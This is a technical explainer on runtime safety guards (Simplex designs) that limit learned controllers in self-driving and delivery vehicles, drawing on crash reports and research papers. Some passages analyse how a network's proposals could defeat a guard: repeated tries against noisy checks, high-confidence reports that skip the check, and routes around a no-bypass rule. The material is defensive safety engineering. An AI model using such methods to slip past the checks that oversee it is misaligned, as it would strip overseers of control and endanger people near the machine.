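The safety proofs for switches and filters assume that the guard knows the machine's true state. Suppose the delivery vehicle's maker removes the radar and gives the braking program the network's list of obstacles instead. The proof that the program brakes for every listed obstacle within the stopping distance is still valid. But if the network overlooks a parked van, the van is not on the list, and the vehicle drives into it. If the network overlooks one obstacle in a thousand, the guarded vehicle does too, however carefully engineers verify the braking program.

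Bloomfield and Rushby call a machine's picture of its immediate surroundings its local model, and ask whether engineers can assure the guard's local model by conventional means. Engineers can do this for an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, because the guard needs only a position from an ordinary navigation system. But a self-driving car's guard has to know about other road users, and the usual way to detect them is with a neural network.

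*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three of them, the car did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, and the impact cushion in front of a barrier. In the fourth, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors had registered her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined where she was going.

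### Detecting obstacles without a neural network

Bansal and colleagues argue that a guard needs much less from perception than a driving program does. A vehicle avoids collisions if it stays out of every occupied area, whatever the objects there are. For each obstacle in view, the guard therefore needs only the distance to it and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. Underestimating the distance makes the vehicle slower but not less safe, while the size of any overestimate needs a firm limit. The guard doesn't have to detect a car behind a wall if it detects the wall. Knowing an object's type helps to predict its movements and plan a smooth route, but the guard can leave those tasks to the network.

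The obstacle detector is Depth Clustering, an existing program that uses geometry instead of learning. It reads a rotating lidar whose lasers point at different angles, one above another. In each direction, the program starts with the lowest beam, which should hit the road, and calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays at zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold of 10°, the program treats that point and all those above it as part of an obstacle.

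For an upright obstacle on a flat road, a short proof shows that the program detects the obstacle whenever two neighbouring beams hit it:

1. The beam below these two hits the road, where the slope is zero.
2. Let α be the slope of the line from that point on the road to the lower point on the obstacle. The line between the two points on the obstacle is vertical, so its slope is 90°.
3. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

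If only one beam hits the obstacle, the program detects it only if α itself exceeds 10°.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a lidar 2 m above the road, with neighbouring beams 0.4° apart. One beam hits the road at 28.6 m. The next two would hit an upright surface 30 m away at heights of 0.11 m and 0.32 m. Both hit a box 0.4 m high, so the program detects it. Only the lower beam hits a box 0.2 m high, and α is then about 4.6°, so the program classifies the box as road.

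The gaps between beams widen with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. The exact minimum height goes up and down with distance, depending on where the beams fall. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above all these values, which gives a simple guarantee. The program detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar's height, its beam angles and the threshold. An obstacle as tall as two gaps always catches two beams. For the delivery vehicle's lidar, two gaps come to less than 1.5% of the distance beyond about 8 m, so *k* = 0.015 and *b* = 0 are sufficient there.

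The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which may not happen in fog, rain or dust, or with a very shiny, dark or transparent surface. The obstacle must also be wide enough for the beams to hit it (the minimum width is less than 20 cm at 75 m), and at least one beam must hit the road in front of it. Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping roads, leaning obstacles, measurement noise, and objects with a gap underneath, such as the body of a car. But a surface that rises less steeply than the threshold always counts as road. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The full program then filters out noise and groups points into objects, and the guarantee would no longer hold if a filter discarded the two points on a low box.

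The researchers tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public collection of recordings by Waymo, a robotaxi company. They required the program to cover at least 75% of the line that each obstacle blocks, and not to overestimate its distance by more than 10 cm plus 5%.

| Stage of the test | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for a beam to hit the road in front of them | 93,030 |
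| At risk of collision with the car | 7,565 |
| Passed the automatic check | 7,402 |
| Failed because the label was larger than the object or out of place | 153 |
| Failed because the program split one vehicle into two objects | 10 |
| Missed | 0 |

The researchers inspected the 163 failures by hand and decided that none was a real miss. This is encouraging, but all ten split detections came from the same vehicle in consecutive lidar readings. The 7,565 cases therefore include many repeated views of the same objects and represent far fewer independent demands. The test also provides little evidence about low obstacles, because most road users are much taller than the program's minimum height, which was under half a metre everywhere within the lidar's 75 m range. The figures do not cover false alarms.

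### How detection range limits speed

A guard that detects obstacles reliably only up to a certain distance can prevent collisions only if the vehicle can stop within that distance. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) turn this into a speed limit. Suppose the vehicle holds its speed *v* during a delay *L* and then brakes at the guaranteed rate *a*. It covers vL + v²/(2a) before it stops. Setting this equal to the guaranteed range *D*, less any safety margin, and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

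v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the delivery vehicle, with 6 m/s² of braking, a delay of 0.1 s and no margin, the limits are:

| Lowest obstacle the guard must detect | Guaranteed range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 10 m | 10.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 20 m | 14.9 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 40 m | 21.3 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 60 m | 26.2 m/s |

Doubling the range from 20 m to 40 m raises the speed limit by only 43%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The minimum height in the first column has to come from a regulator or a safety standard. A person lying in the road may be less than 0.3 m high, so a rule that allowed 14.9 m/s might not protect that person.

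Weather also changes the limit. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A lidar with a range of 75 m would then reach 7.5 m in haze, where the delivery vehicle could travel at up to 8.9 m/s. In dense fog it would reach 0.75 m. The lowest beam of the roof lidar on Waymo's cars hits the road 6.7 m away, so with that range no beam would return from the road and the guarantee would not apply. The guard therefore needs a measure of its lidar's current range, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

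### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex adds a guard to a complete self-driving system, in this case Apollo 5.0 from the Chinese company Baidu. The guard enforces the speed limit and takes these steps whenever new detections arrive:

1. Depth Clustering produces a list of obstacles from the lidar, and Apollo's neural networks produce their own list.
2. For each obstacle on the lidar list, the guard checks whether the networks' list covers it.
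3. If it does not, the guard works out where the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given its speed and the fastest it could accelerate.
4. If the car's planned path could meet the obstacle in that time, the guard brakes.

The guard therefore checks that the driving software has detected each obstacle, but not that the software will avoid it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the networks miss the deer, the guard brakes, but it releases the brakes once they detect the deer, even if the car then hits it. The researchers reason that hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and that the guard cannot determine this. The delivery vehicle's braking program brakes even for obstacles the driving software has detected, which protects against bad planning as well as missed obstacles but causes more interventions.

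The researchers tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs. The car started at 5 to 40 m/s, with another vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead in its lane. In a third of the runs, Apollo drove alone. In another third, the car braked fully from the start, to show the best that braking could achieve. In the rest, the guard was active and the researchers deleted the obstacle from the networks' output. The guarded car did as well as the car that braked from the start at speeds below the calculated limit of 17.7 m/s, but collided more often above it.

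The speed limit shows how restrictive a guarantee can be. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but the limit of 17.7 m/s corresponds to a guaranteed range of only about 21 m for the rear of a car, which the researchers assumed to be 0.75 m high. A lidar with more beams could raise the limit. The limit is also slightly too high because the calculation allowed for a delay of only 10 ms. The researchers measured up to 38 ms for Depth Clustering and up to 10 ms more for the guard's checks. Using 48 ms would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

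These runs support the guard's logic, but they are weaker evidence about real roads because the lidar, the obstacle and the network failure were all artificial. The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered the woman in Arizona, who was crossing the road. A guard that detects only that something exists will also brake for an empty cardboard box if the networks have not listed it. Its only response is a full stop, which does not help when a lorry approaches from the side. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions.

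In another test, with the obstacle in the next lane and no deleted detections, the guard slowed the car only slightly. But this was a single scenario with a starting speed of 1 m/s, and *Synergistic Simplex* reports that the design can reduce performance substantially even when the networks make no mistakes.

### Situations that a guard cannot tell apart

The delivery vehicle's radar sometimes mistakes a manhole cover for an obstacle. Its engineers could make the guard less sensitive, but the guard might then miss a steel toolbox lying in the road. Wan and colleagues prove that no guard can avoid this kind of trade-off if harmless and dangerous objects produce sensor readings that are too similar.

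Take an action, such as driving on at the same speed, that is safe in one situation (the manhole cover) and unsafe in another (the toolbox). Let α now be the chance that the guard allows an unsafe action when there is a toolbox, and β the chance that it refuses to let the vehicle drive on when there is only a manhole cover. The third number, δ, is the total variation distance between the readings. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of readings. If δ is 0, the readings have the same distribution in both situations. If it is 1, they never overlap. The theorem is

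α + β + δ ≥ 1

and the proof takes three steps:

1. When there is a toolbox, driving on is unsafe, so the guard allows it with probability at most α.
2. The guard's decision depends only on its readings and perhaps on a random choice of its own. By the definition of δ, the probability that it allows driving on can therefore differ by at most δ between the two situations. With a manhole cover, it is at most α + δ.
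3. But with a manhole cover, the guard allows driving on with probability at least 1 − β. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

Suppose the guard may overlook no more than one toolbox in a thousand. The theorem then sets a minimum rate of needless braking:

| δ | Smallest share of manhole covers for which the guard must brake |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.9% |

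To keep both error rates at one in a thousand, δ has to be at least 0.998, so the readings must hardly overlap.

The guard can collect more readings as it approaches, but this may not help enough. For sensors whose readings depend linearly on the state, with independent, normally distributed noise, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of readings. If the limit is 0.1 for one reading, it reaches 0.998 only at the hundredth. At one reading every 0.1 s, that takes ten seconds, during which a vehicle at 15 m/s travels 150 m. If the two situations produce identical readings, more readings will not distinguish them.

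The paper is a draft, and it acknowledges that control theorists already knew the case where δ is zero. But the proof is short enough for readers to check, and it makes no assumption about how the guard works, so a neural network with the same radar readings would face the same limit. A camera might raise δ a great deal, because a toolbox and a manhole cover look different, but engineers would then have to assure the program that interprets the image.

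Wan and colleagues describe three ways to live with situations that the guard can't distinguish:

- **Exclude the dangerous situation by design.** The delivery vehicle could run on a fenced track where nobody can leave a toolbox. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for shuttle buses, which would not need sophisticated perception on a dedicated track.
- **Allow only actions that are safe in both situations.** The vehicle could slow down and steer around the object, whatever it is.
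- **Use the fallback.** If no proposed action is safe in both situations, the guard stops the vehicle. This works only if stopping is itself safe in both.

The list is complete only for designs that must be safe in every situation the guard cannot rule out. A maker could instead accept a small risk of hitting a toolbox if toolboxes are rarely on the road and the damage is slight.

Perception Simplex uses the first two of these methods. On the delivery vehicle's lidar, a narrow plank 10 cm high and 30 m away can lie entirely between two beams. The readings are then the same as for an empty road, so δ is zero. A guard that always braked for the plank would also brake on every empty road. If a road rule keeps such low objects off the road, the designers can ignore them. Otherwise, the vehicle must drive slowly enough to stop once the plank comes within the guaranteed range. At that speed, it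 can safely drive on for another 0.1 s whether or not the plank is there.

### Limiting the error of a learned perception system

A guard that uses only geometry cannot detect a red light, and one that uses lidar may not have enough range for a fast road. Some designers therefore let the guard use a neural network's output but limit how much it relies on that output.

A perception contract states how far a network's output may be from the truth under given conditions. For example, it might require the network to report the distance to any vehicle within 60 m, in daylight, with an error of no more than 5%. If the network reports 30 m, the guard can assume that the true distance is at least 28.6 m and brake accordingly. Engineers can prove that the guard is safe as long as the network's error stays within the contract's limits, but they still need evidence that it does.

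That evidence is hard to obtain, because images of a vehicle are as hard to define as images of a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby mention research that verifies contracts for some aspects of perception, notably lane detection. They add that conventional programs can also detect lanes, though these may be hard to verify too. A limit on distance errors also does not cover a vehicle that the network fails to report at all, and Bansal and colleagues found this failure in most of the crashes they reviewed. A contract can forbid such omissions, but engineers would have to support that rule mainly with tests. The safety claim therefore relies fully on the learned part, but only for the behaviour that the contract describes.

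A filter can also use a range of possible states instead of a single estimate, and accept only commands that are safe in all of them. Suppose the delivery vehicle's barrier filter, with γ at 1, estimates a gap of 30 m at 15 m/s. If the estimate is exact, the filter requires 1.5 m/s² of braking. If the estimate could be off by 3 m, the filter must assume a gap of 27 m and requires 2.7 m/s². A more precise estimate lets the filter accept more of the network's commands, but the guarantee stays the same as long as the true state lies within the range.

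GUARDIAN, a 2026 design by Rober, Rose and How, applies safety filtering to machines whose perception model may be under adversarial attack, in which someone alters the sensor input to mislead the model. Wan and colleagues group it with other designs that keep a machine safe despite errors in the estimated state. Whether such a filter's safety claim relies on a learned component depends on where its error limit comes from. A physical limit on a lidar's noise requires no trust in a network. If a network supplies the estimate, the claim depends on the network's error staying within the assumed range, as it does with a contract. For small networks, a robustness proof may limit how far an attacker can shift the estimate, but not how wrong the estimate was before the attack.

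Statistical error limits can also be too narrow. Wan and colleagues give the example of a state with 13 quantities, each with its own 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 true values lie inside their intervals is only about 51%. Engineers would have to widen each interval by almost half to reach 95% for all 13 together without assuming independence. An error limit measured on trips with one controller may also fail after that controller is retrained, because the new network may take the vehicle into situations where the perception system makes larger errors.

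### Different sensors and narrower conditions

Engineers can also give the guard its own sensors, or its own program for interpreting data from the main system's sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the guard's perception could be simpler than the main system's. The main system has to detect whether an object is a cyclist and where the cyclist is looking, while the guard could treat every object as a box with a generous margin around it. They expect this to improve safety, but say that strong confidence in the simpler system is hard to justify if it is also learned.

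Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of perception systems are generally more reliable than their members. They doubt that anyone can establish how much more reliable a particular combination is, since some scenes are hard for every system. They mention an accident in which a pedestrian ended up under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such a scene. Developers keep collecting such unusual cases and do not seem to run out of them.

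The designers also have to decide what the guard does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both. If a program merges the reports into a single picture, it can add errors of its own. Uber's car used cameras, radar and lidar, but the program that combined their data prioritized first one sensor and then another, which contributed to the changing classifications. Bloomfield and Rushby say that better methods are now in use but that nobody knows how to assure them.

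Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a system that predicts what its sensors should report next and investigates when the prediction fails. If a car ahead suddenly disappears, the system might infer that an undetected vehicle, such as a white truck against a bright sky, is blocking the view, and change lanes as a precaution. They claim only modest confidence for this approach, and count on learned perception only to reduce how often a conventional emergency guard has to act.

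They also propose narrowing the conditions in which each guard has to work. They call each set of conditions a *micro-ODD*, a small part of the operational design domain chosen to suit one way of detecting and avoiding hazards. In slow traffic, the guard might use a forward-facing radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and respond by reducing speed. A separate detector identifies the current conditions and selects the right guard. Each guard should then cause fewer false alarms and respond less abruptly than one that has to work everywhere.

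This moves part of the problem to the detector. Suppose the delivery vehicle has one guard for dry roads, which relies on 6 m/s² of braking, and another for wet roads, which relies on 3 m/s². With a detection range of 40 m, the guards limit speed to 21.3 m/s and 15.2 m/s respectively. If the detector selects the dry-road guard on a wet road, a vehicle at 21.3 m/s needs about 78 m to stop. It would still be travelling at about 15 m/s when it hit an obstacle first detected 40 m away.

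Bloomfield and Rushby think that recognising the conditions is fairly simple, and that engineers might do it without machine learning or with a learned component they can examine closely enough to trust. The safety argument avoids relying on a learned part only if both the detector and the guards are conventional. How hard the detector's task is depends on how the designers divide up the conditions. A conventional program can use a stored map to tell a motorway from a city street, but a map does not show whether the road is wet.

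## What may pass between the learned part and the guard

When a guard relies on a learned detector to determine whether the road is dry, a learned component influences the guard that is supposed to limit it. Designers therefore have to control what the two parts exchange. The network sends proposed commands to the guard. It may also send information, such as the positions of lane markings, and the guard may send back limits that the next proposal must stay within. Each of these exchanges can weaken the guarantee in a different way, and so can any hardware the two parts share.

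### Why testing proposals one at a time fails

The safety proof for Simplex concerns a controller that proposes one command per cycle. Many learned planners instead generate several candidate actions and submit them until the guard accepts one. Wan and colleagues show that this can defeat a guard that tests each proposal separately and has a small chance of error each time.

Suppose a lorry blocks the delivery vehicle's lane. The network proposes several ways to steer around it, all unsafe. The guard takes a fresh, noisy measurement for each proposal and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the guard accepts at least one of *k* unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

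| Unsafe proposals tried | Errors independent | Errors never coincide (worst case) | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

The last column describes a guard that checks every proposal using the same measurement, so a bad measurement affects all the tests alike and further tries add no risk. In the other columns, the risk grows as the network tries different proposals, even if it is not searching for the guard's errors.

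The designers could allow at most ten tries and reduce the error rate of each test to 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. But a stricter test rejects more safe proposals, and the network can start again in the next control cycle, 0.1 s later.

Wan and colleagues recommend that the guard certify a whole set of actions at once. The delivery vehicle's barrier filter did this when, at 15 m/s and with a gap of 27 to 33 m, it accepted any braking of at least 2.7 m/s². If the true gap lies in that range, every command in the set is safe, and the network can try a thousand of them without adding any risk. The guard can be wrong only if the true gap lies outside the range, which is a single error however many commands the network proposes.

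They also prove that no weaker condition is enough if the guarantee must cover every possible network. The machine can execute an unsafe proposal only if the approved set contains one, and whenever it does, some network would pick it. The worst-case chance of executing an unsafe proposal therefore equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action. "Unsafe" here means that nobody has shown that the fallback could recover afterwards, so such an action may turn out to be harmless.

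### A bound that survives retraining

From this result, Wan and colleagues derive a bound for a whole mission. Whatever network makes the proposals, the probability that the machine breaks its safety rule at any time is at most

Γ + Σεₜ + η

- Γ covers state estimation. It is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the range of states that the guard considers possible.
- εₜ covers the admission computation, which decides what to approve. It is the probability that, at check *t*, the approved set contains an action that would be unsafe in some state within that range. The bound adds these probabilities over all the checks.
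- η covers the design-time certificate, the engineers' proof that the fallback and the approved actions keep the machine safe. It is the probability that this proof does not hold for the real machine, for instance because a gust is stronger than the engineers assumed.

If none of these three failures occurs, the machine never breaks the rule. Whenever the guard accepts a proposal, the action is safe in every state within the range, which includes the true state. Whenever it rejects a proposal, the fallback takes over from a state that it can handle. A violation therefore requires at least one of the failures, so its probability is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The bound does not depend on how the network chooses its proposals, so it stays the same if the company retrains the network, replaces it in the middle of a trip, or installs one that seeks out the guard's mistakes.

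The size of each term depends on how the engineers build the guard. A guard that checks every 0.1 s makes 36,000 checks in a one-hour trip. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of approving an unsafe set, the middle term is 0.036, which is far too high. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic computation, such as the stopping-distance formula applied to the shortest possible gap. Engineers can prove once that it never approves an action that is unsafe within the range, and the middle term is then zero. In the original Simplex design, which assumes exact knowledge of the state, Γ is also zero, so only η remains.

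Γ must also hold for every network, so it cannot come from an error limit that engineers measured on one network's trips.

The theorem depends on a no-bypass rule, which lets the machine execute a proposal only if it belongs to the approved set and gives the network no other route to the motors and brakes. Suppose a software fault lets the network's commands skip the guard on one trip in 1,000, and the network would cause a collision on one in ten of those trips. The collision rate is then at least one in 10,000 trips, however good the guard is. The theorem also assumes a single guard. If the delivery vehicle had one guard for its brakes and another for its steering, engineers would need to redo the calculation, because what each guard can safely approve may depend on what the other does.

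Wan and colleagues conclude that a company can retrain or replace the network without a new safety argument. This is right for the part of the argument that depends on the guard, but η has to include any doubt about the guard's design. If assessors think there is a 1% chance that the guard contains a critical fault, the bound cannot be lower than 1%, because it has to hold even for a network that triggers the fault on every trip. Littlewood and Rushby's product bound can be much lower because it also uses evidence that the network rarely fails, but the company has to renew that evidence after retraining.

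Retraining can also make the vehicle less useful. If the new network is worse, the guard rejects more of its proposals, so the fallback is in control more often. If sudden stops are dangerous on a particular road, the designers have to include that danger in the safety rule, or the theorem will not cover it.

### Information that the guard can use

The guard can safely use information from the network if the information can only make it stricter. Suppose the guard permits any speed up to 10 m/s, and the network reports a school and outputs a limit of 5 m/s. The guard can apply both limits. If there is no school, the vehicle loses a little time, but every speed still allowed was already safe.

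Information that relaxes the guard, by contrast, can let the learned part avoid being checked. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence. Under that rule, a network that always reported high confidence would never be checked.

A rule with a similar weakness contributed to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005, although no learned software was involved. Littlewood and Rushby describe how two engines stopped during a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the transfer of fuel between tanks. The aircraft used whichever computer seemed healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and produced a warning. The aircraft's warning computer used this device only if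 both fuel computers had failed, and it did not register them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer could judge the fuel level more accurately. The investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning.

Designers still have a good reason to let learned information relax a guard. The guard in Perception Simplex, which checks a car's neural networks against a lidar-based obstacle detector, has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane that the networks missed. *Synergistic Simplex*, published in May 2026, adds a link that sends the network's lane boundaries to the guard. The guard still brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles farther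 to the side.

The design admits an output only if it has the right relation to the network's obstacle detector, the function that the guard is there to check:

| Output | Relation to the network's obstacle detector | Example | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neither feeds into the other | Lane boundaries | Yes |
| Upstream | Feeds into the detector | Preprocessed sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both the detector and the guard |
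| Downstream | Uses the detector's results | Planned path | No, because it would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

The argument for this rule treats the autonomy stack as a diagram in which each function is a point and arrows show where information flows. A fault passes along each arrow with some probability. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car's final plan unsafe, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the guard. These are the chances of an unsafe plan:

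| Fault in the network | Network alone | Perception Simplex | Guard with learned lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane error only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The first row contains the guarantee of Perception Simplex, and the new link preserves it. The last row shows that when both faults occur, the link makes an unsafe plan more likely than under Perception Simplex. If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the chance of an unsafe plan in that case is 0.75 for the network alone, 0.5 under Perception Simplex, and 0.625 when the guard uses learned lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* accepts this increase in exchange for fewer needless stops, on the ground that Perception Simplex never guaranteed safety when lane detection was wrong.

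Passing an upstream output to the guard would do more damage. Under Perception Simplex, if a preprocessing fault makes the network miss an obstacle, that miss cannot cause a collision, because the guard does not use the preprocessed data. If the guard did use it, the same fault could hide the obstacle from both the network and the guard. If the fault had a 0.5 chance of misleading the guard, and the missed obstacle had a 0.5 chance of making the plan unsafe, the risk of a collision would rise from zero to 0.25.

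### Are lane detection and obstacle detection independent?

*Synergistic Simplex* calls two functions independent if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. This condition is much weaker than statistical independence, because two functions can meet it and still depend on a common source. In the experiments, both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections came from TransFuser++, a single end-to-end driving model that takes camera images and lidar data as input.

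If the two outputs share some of the model's internal layers, as outputs of one network usually do, those layers are upstream of the obstacle detector. If the diagram showed them as a separate point, it would also show a path from them to the guard through the lane boundaries. The rule against upstream outputs exists to prevent such paths. The theorem still holds, because it concerns cases where the lanes are correct, but it gives no information about how often the lanes are wrong when the network misses an obstacle.

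Suppose lane detection is wrong on 1% of demands and the network misses an obstacle on 1%. If the errors were statistically independent, both would occur on one demand in 10,000. If low sun causes both, they could coincide on as many as one in 100. Training two networks separately would reduce the problem without removing it, because both might still fail in low sun.

*Synergistic Simplex* defends its reliance on correct lane detection by comparing it to reliance on brakes. Every Simplex design assumes that the brakes work, and a car that misjudges its lane is in danger with or without the new link. But brake engineers can usually support a failure rate with physical analysis and long experience of the same part, while a lane detector is learned and may change with each retraining. The link also makes new accidents possible. If the network misses a parked van and places it in the wrong lane,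 Perception Simplex brakes, whereas the new guard may only release the throttle.

By Wan and colleagues' standard, the lane boundaries relax the guard, so the safety bound should include the probability of a lane error. Designers could reduce this risk by having the guard always brake for an obstacle directly in front of the vehicle and use the learned lanes only for obstacles to the side. They could also obtain the lanes from a stored map and a conventional position sensor, although roadworks may make the map wrong.

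### The driving tests

The researchers tested the link in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road with no other traffic, in daylight and clear weather. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
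|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Guard with learned lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle in the next lane, so every stop in that test was needless. The learned lanes prevented most of these stops. In the remaining runs, the guard braked because the obstacle appeared to extend slightly past the lane boundary into the car's lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither guarded car finished its route, but the researchers ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car.

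The tests are good evidence that lane information makes the guard less conservative in this situation, but weak evidence about safety. At 95% confidence, ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, and these ten all repeated one scenario. The researchers also assumed that the lane boundaries were correct. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying recorded commands, which did not disturb the lane output, so the tests could not show how often both outputs fail together.

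### Sending limits back to the planner

Information can also flow from the guard to the network. When Perception Simplex finds an obstacle that the network missed, it stops the car, even if there is room to drive around. *Synergistic Simplex* adds a link that gives the planner a chance to respond first:

1. The planner proposes an action, and the guard checks it.
2. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
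3. If it fails, the guard sends the planner the constraint that it violated, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new action.
4. The guard checks the new action. If it passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the guard applies its own safe action.

The car therefore executes only actions that have passed the check or come from the guard, so the planner cannot make the car unsafe by ignoring or misusing the constraint. Wan and colleagues' theorem holds even for a network that can see the entire approved set. If the check were statistical, the second attempt would increase the risk. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, it would raise the chance of accepting an unsafe action to almost 10%.

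The exchange takes time, and the proof requires the guard's safe action to still be available when the exchange ends. If the delivery vehicle is moving at 15 m/s and waits half a second for a new plan, it travels 7.5 m. The guard must either send the constraint half a second earlier or start braking during the wait.

TransFuser++ has no input for such constraints, so the researchers tested this link with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) with a missed obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the zone where the guard would brake. The researchers contrast this result with the CARLA runs, in which no guarded car finished. But those runs used a different driving system and ended at the first full stop, so the comparison does not show how much of the 74% was due to the link. The researchers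 also did not test the two links together in one vehicle. The links' separate proofs do not cover a planner that avoids an obstacle by moving into a lane whose boundaries the guard has taken from the same network.

### Hardware that both parts use

Controlling the information that passes between the network and the guard does not help if one fault can disable both. In the earlier example based on Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the guard kept the delivery vehicle's collisions to at most one in ten million hours, but only if shared parts caused none. If the network and the guard share a power cable, and a cable fault leaves the vehicle unable to brake once in a million hours, that fault alone could cause ten times as many collisions.

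*S3A* (2012) explains that early Simplex designs ran the main controller, the fallback and the decision module as application programs, so the machine's safety also depended on the operating system and other supporting software they shared. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes the fallback or the decision module removes the protection. The decision module and fallback also have to run in every control cycle, so even without a crash, a network that takes up too much processor time could make them late.

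Bak, Chivukula and colleagues addressed this with separate hardware in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009). System-Level Simplex keeps the complex controller on an ordinary processor but moves the fallback and the decision module to an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, so the guard doesn't need the main processor or its operating system. The system remained robust when the researchers deliberately caused faults in the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied the design to a pacemaker.

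A separate chip can enforce the no-bypass rule physically if it is the only part connected to the motors and brakes. *S3A* applies the same idea to security, for cases where malware may have taken over the complex controller.

The extra hardware adds cost and weight. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum and rover used a cheaper single computer divided into two isolated parts, but a fault in the processor could still affect both. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) also uses a single processor, and recovers from faults by restarting the whole system. This works only if the machine stays safe during the restart. If the delivery vehicle's computer took two seconds to restart and the brakes did nothing in the meantime, the vehicle would travel another 30 m at 15 m/s, so its guard would have to act at about 51 m instead of 21 m. Brakes that engage automatically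 when the computer stops would avoid most of this extra distance.

Separate computers can still receive the same wrong data. If one program converts the raw lidar signals into distances for both the network and the guard, a fault in that program can hide an obstacle from both, even if they run on different chips.

### The Learmonth accident

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The first movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The aircraft's control software was conventional, and much of the system was separate and redundant.

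The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the accident. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes three primary flight control computers, which could take over from one another, and two secondary computers with different hardware and software. Each computer had a command channel and a monitor channel, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels but worked from the same specification.

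The computers received the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from three sensor units. They processed the readings as follows:

1. Normally, they used the average of units 1 and 2 and limited how fast this value could change.
2. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, they kept the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
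4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they used the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or comparing the readings with the median.

These steps could handle a single false reading, or one that stayed wrong. But unit 1 was sending repeated short spikes, and one was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. In Airbus's simulation of the first pitch-down, the true angle was 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so the computers used an average of about 26°.

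Two protective functions responded to this value, one that prevents the aircraft from stalling and one that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators by 10°, which forced the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch. The designers had added these functions to keep the aircraft within safe limits, but the functions caused the accident because they acted on false information about the aircraft's state.

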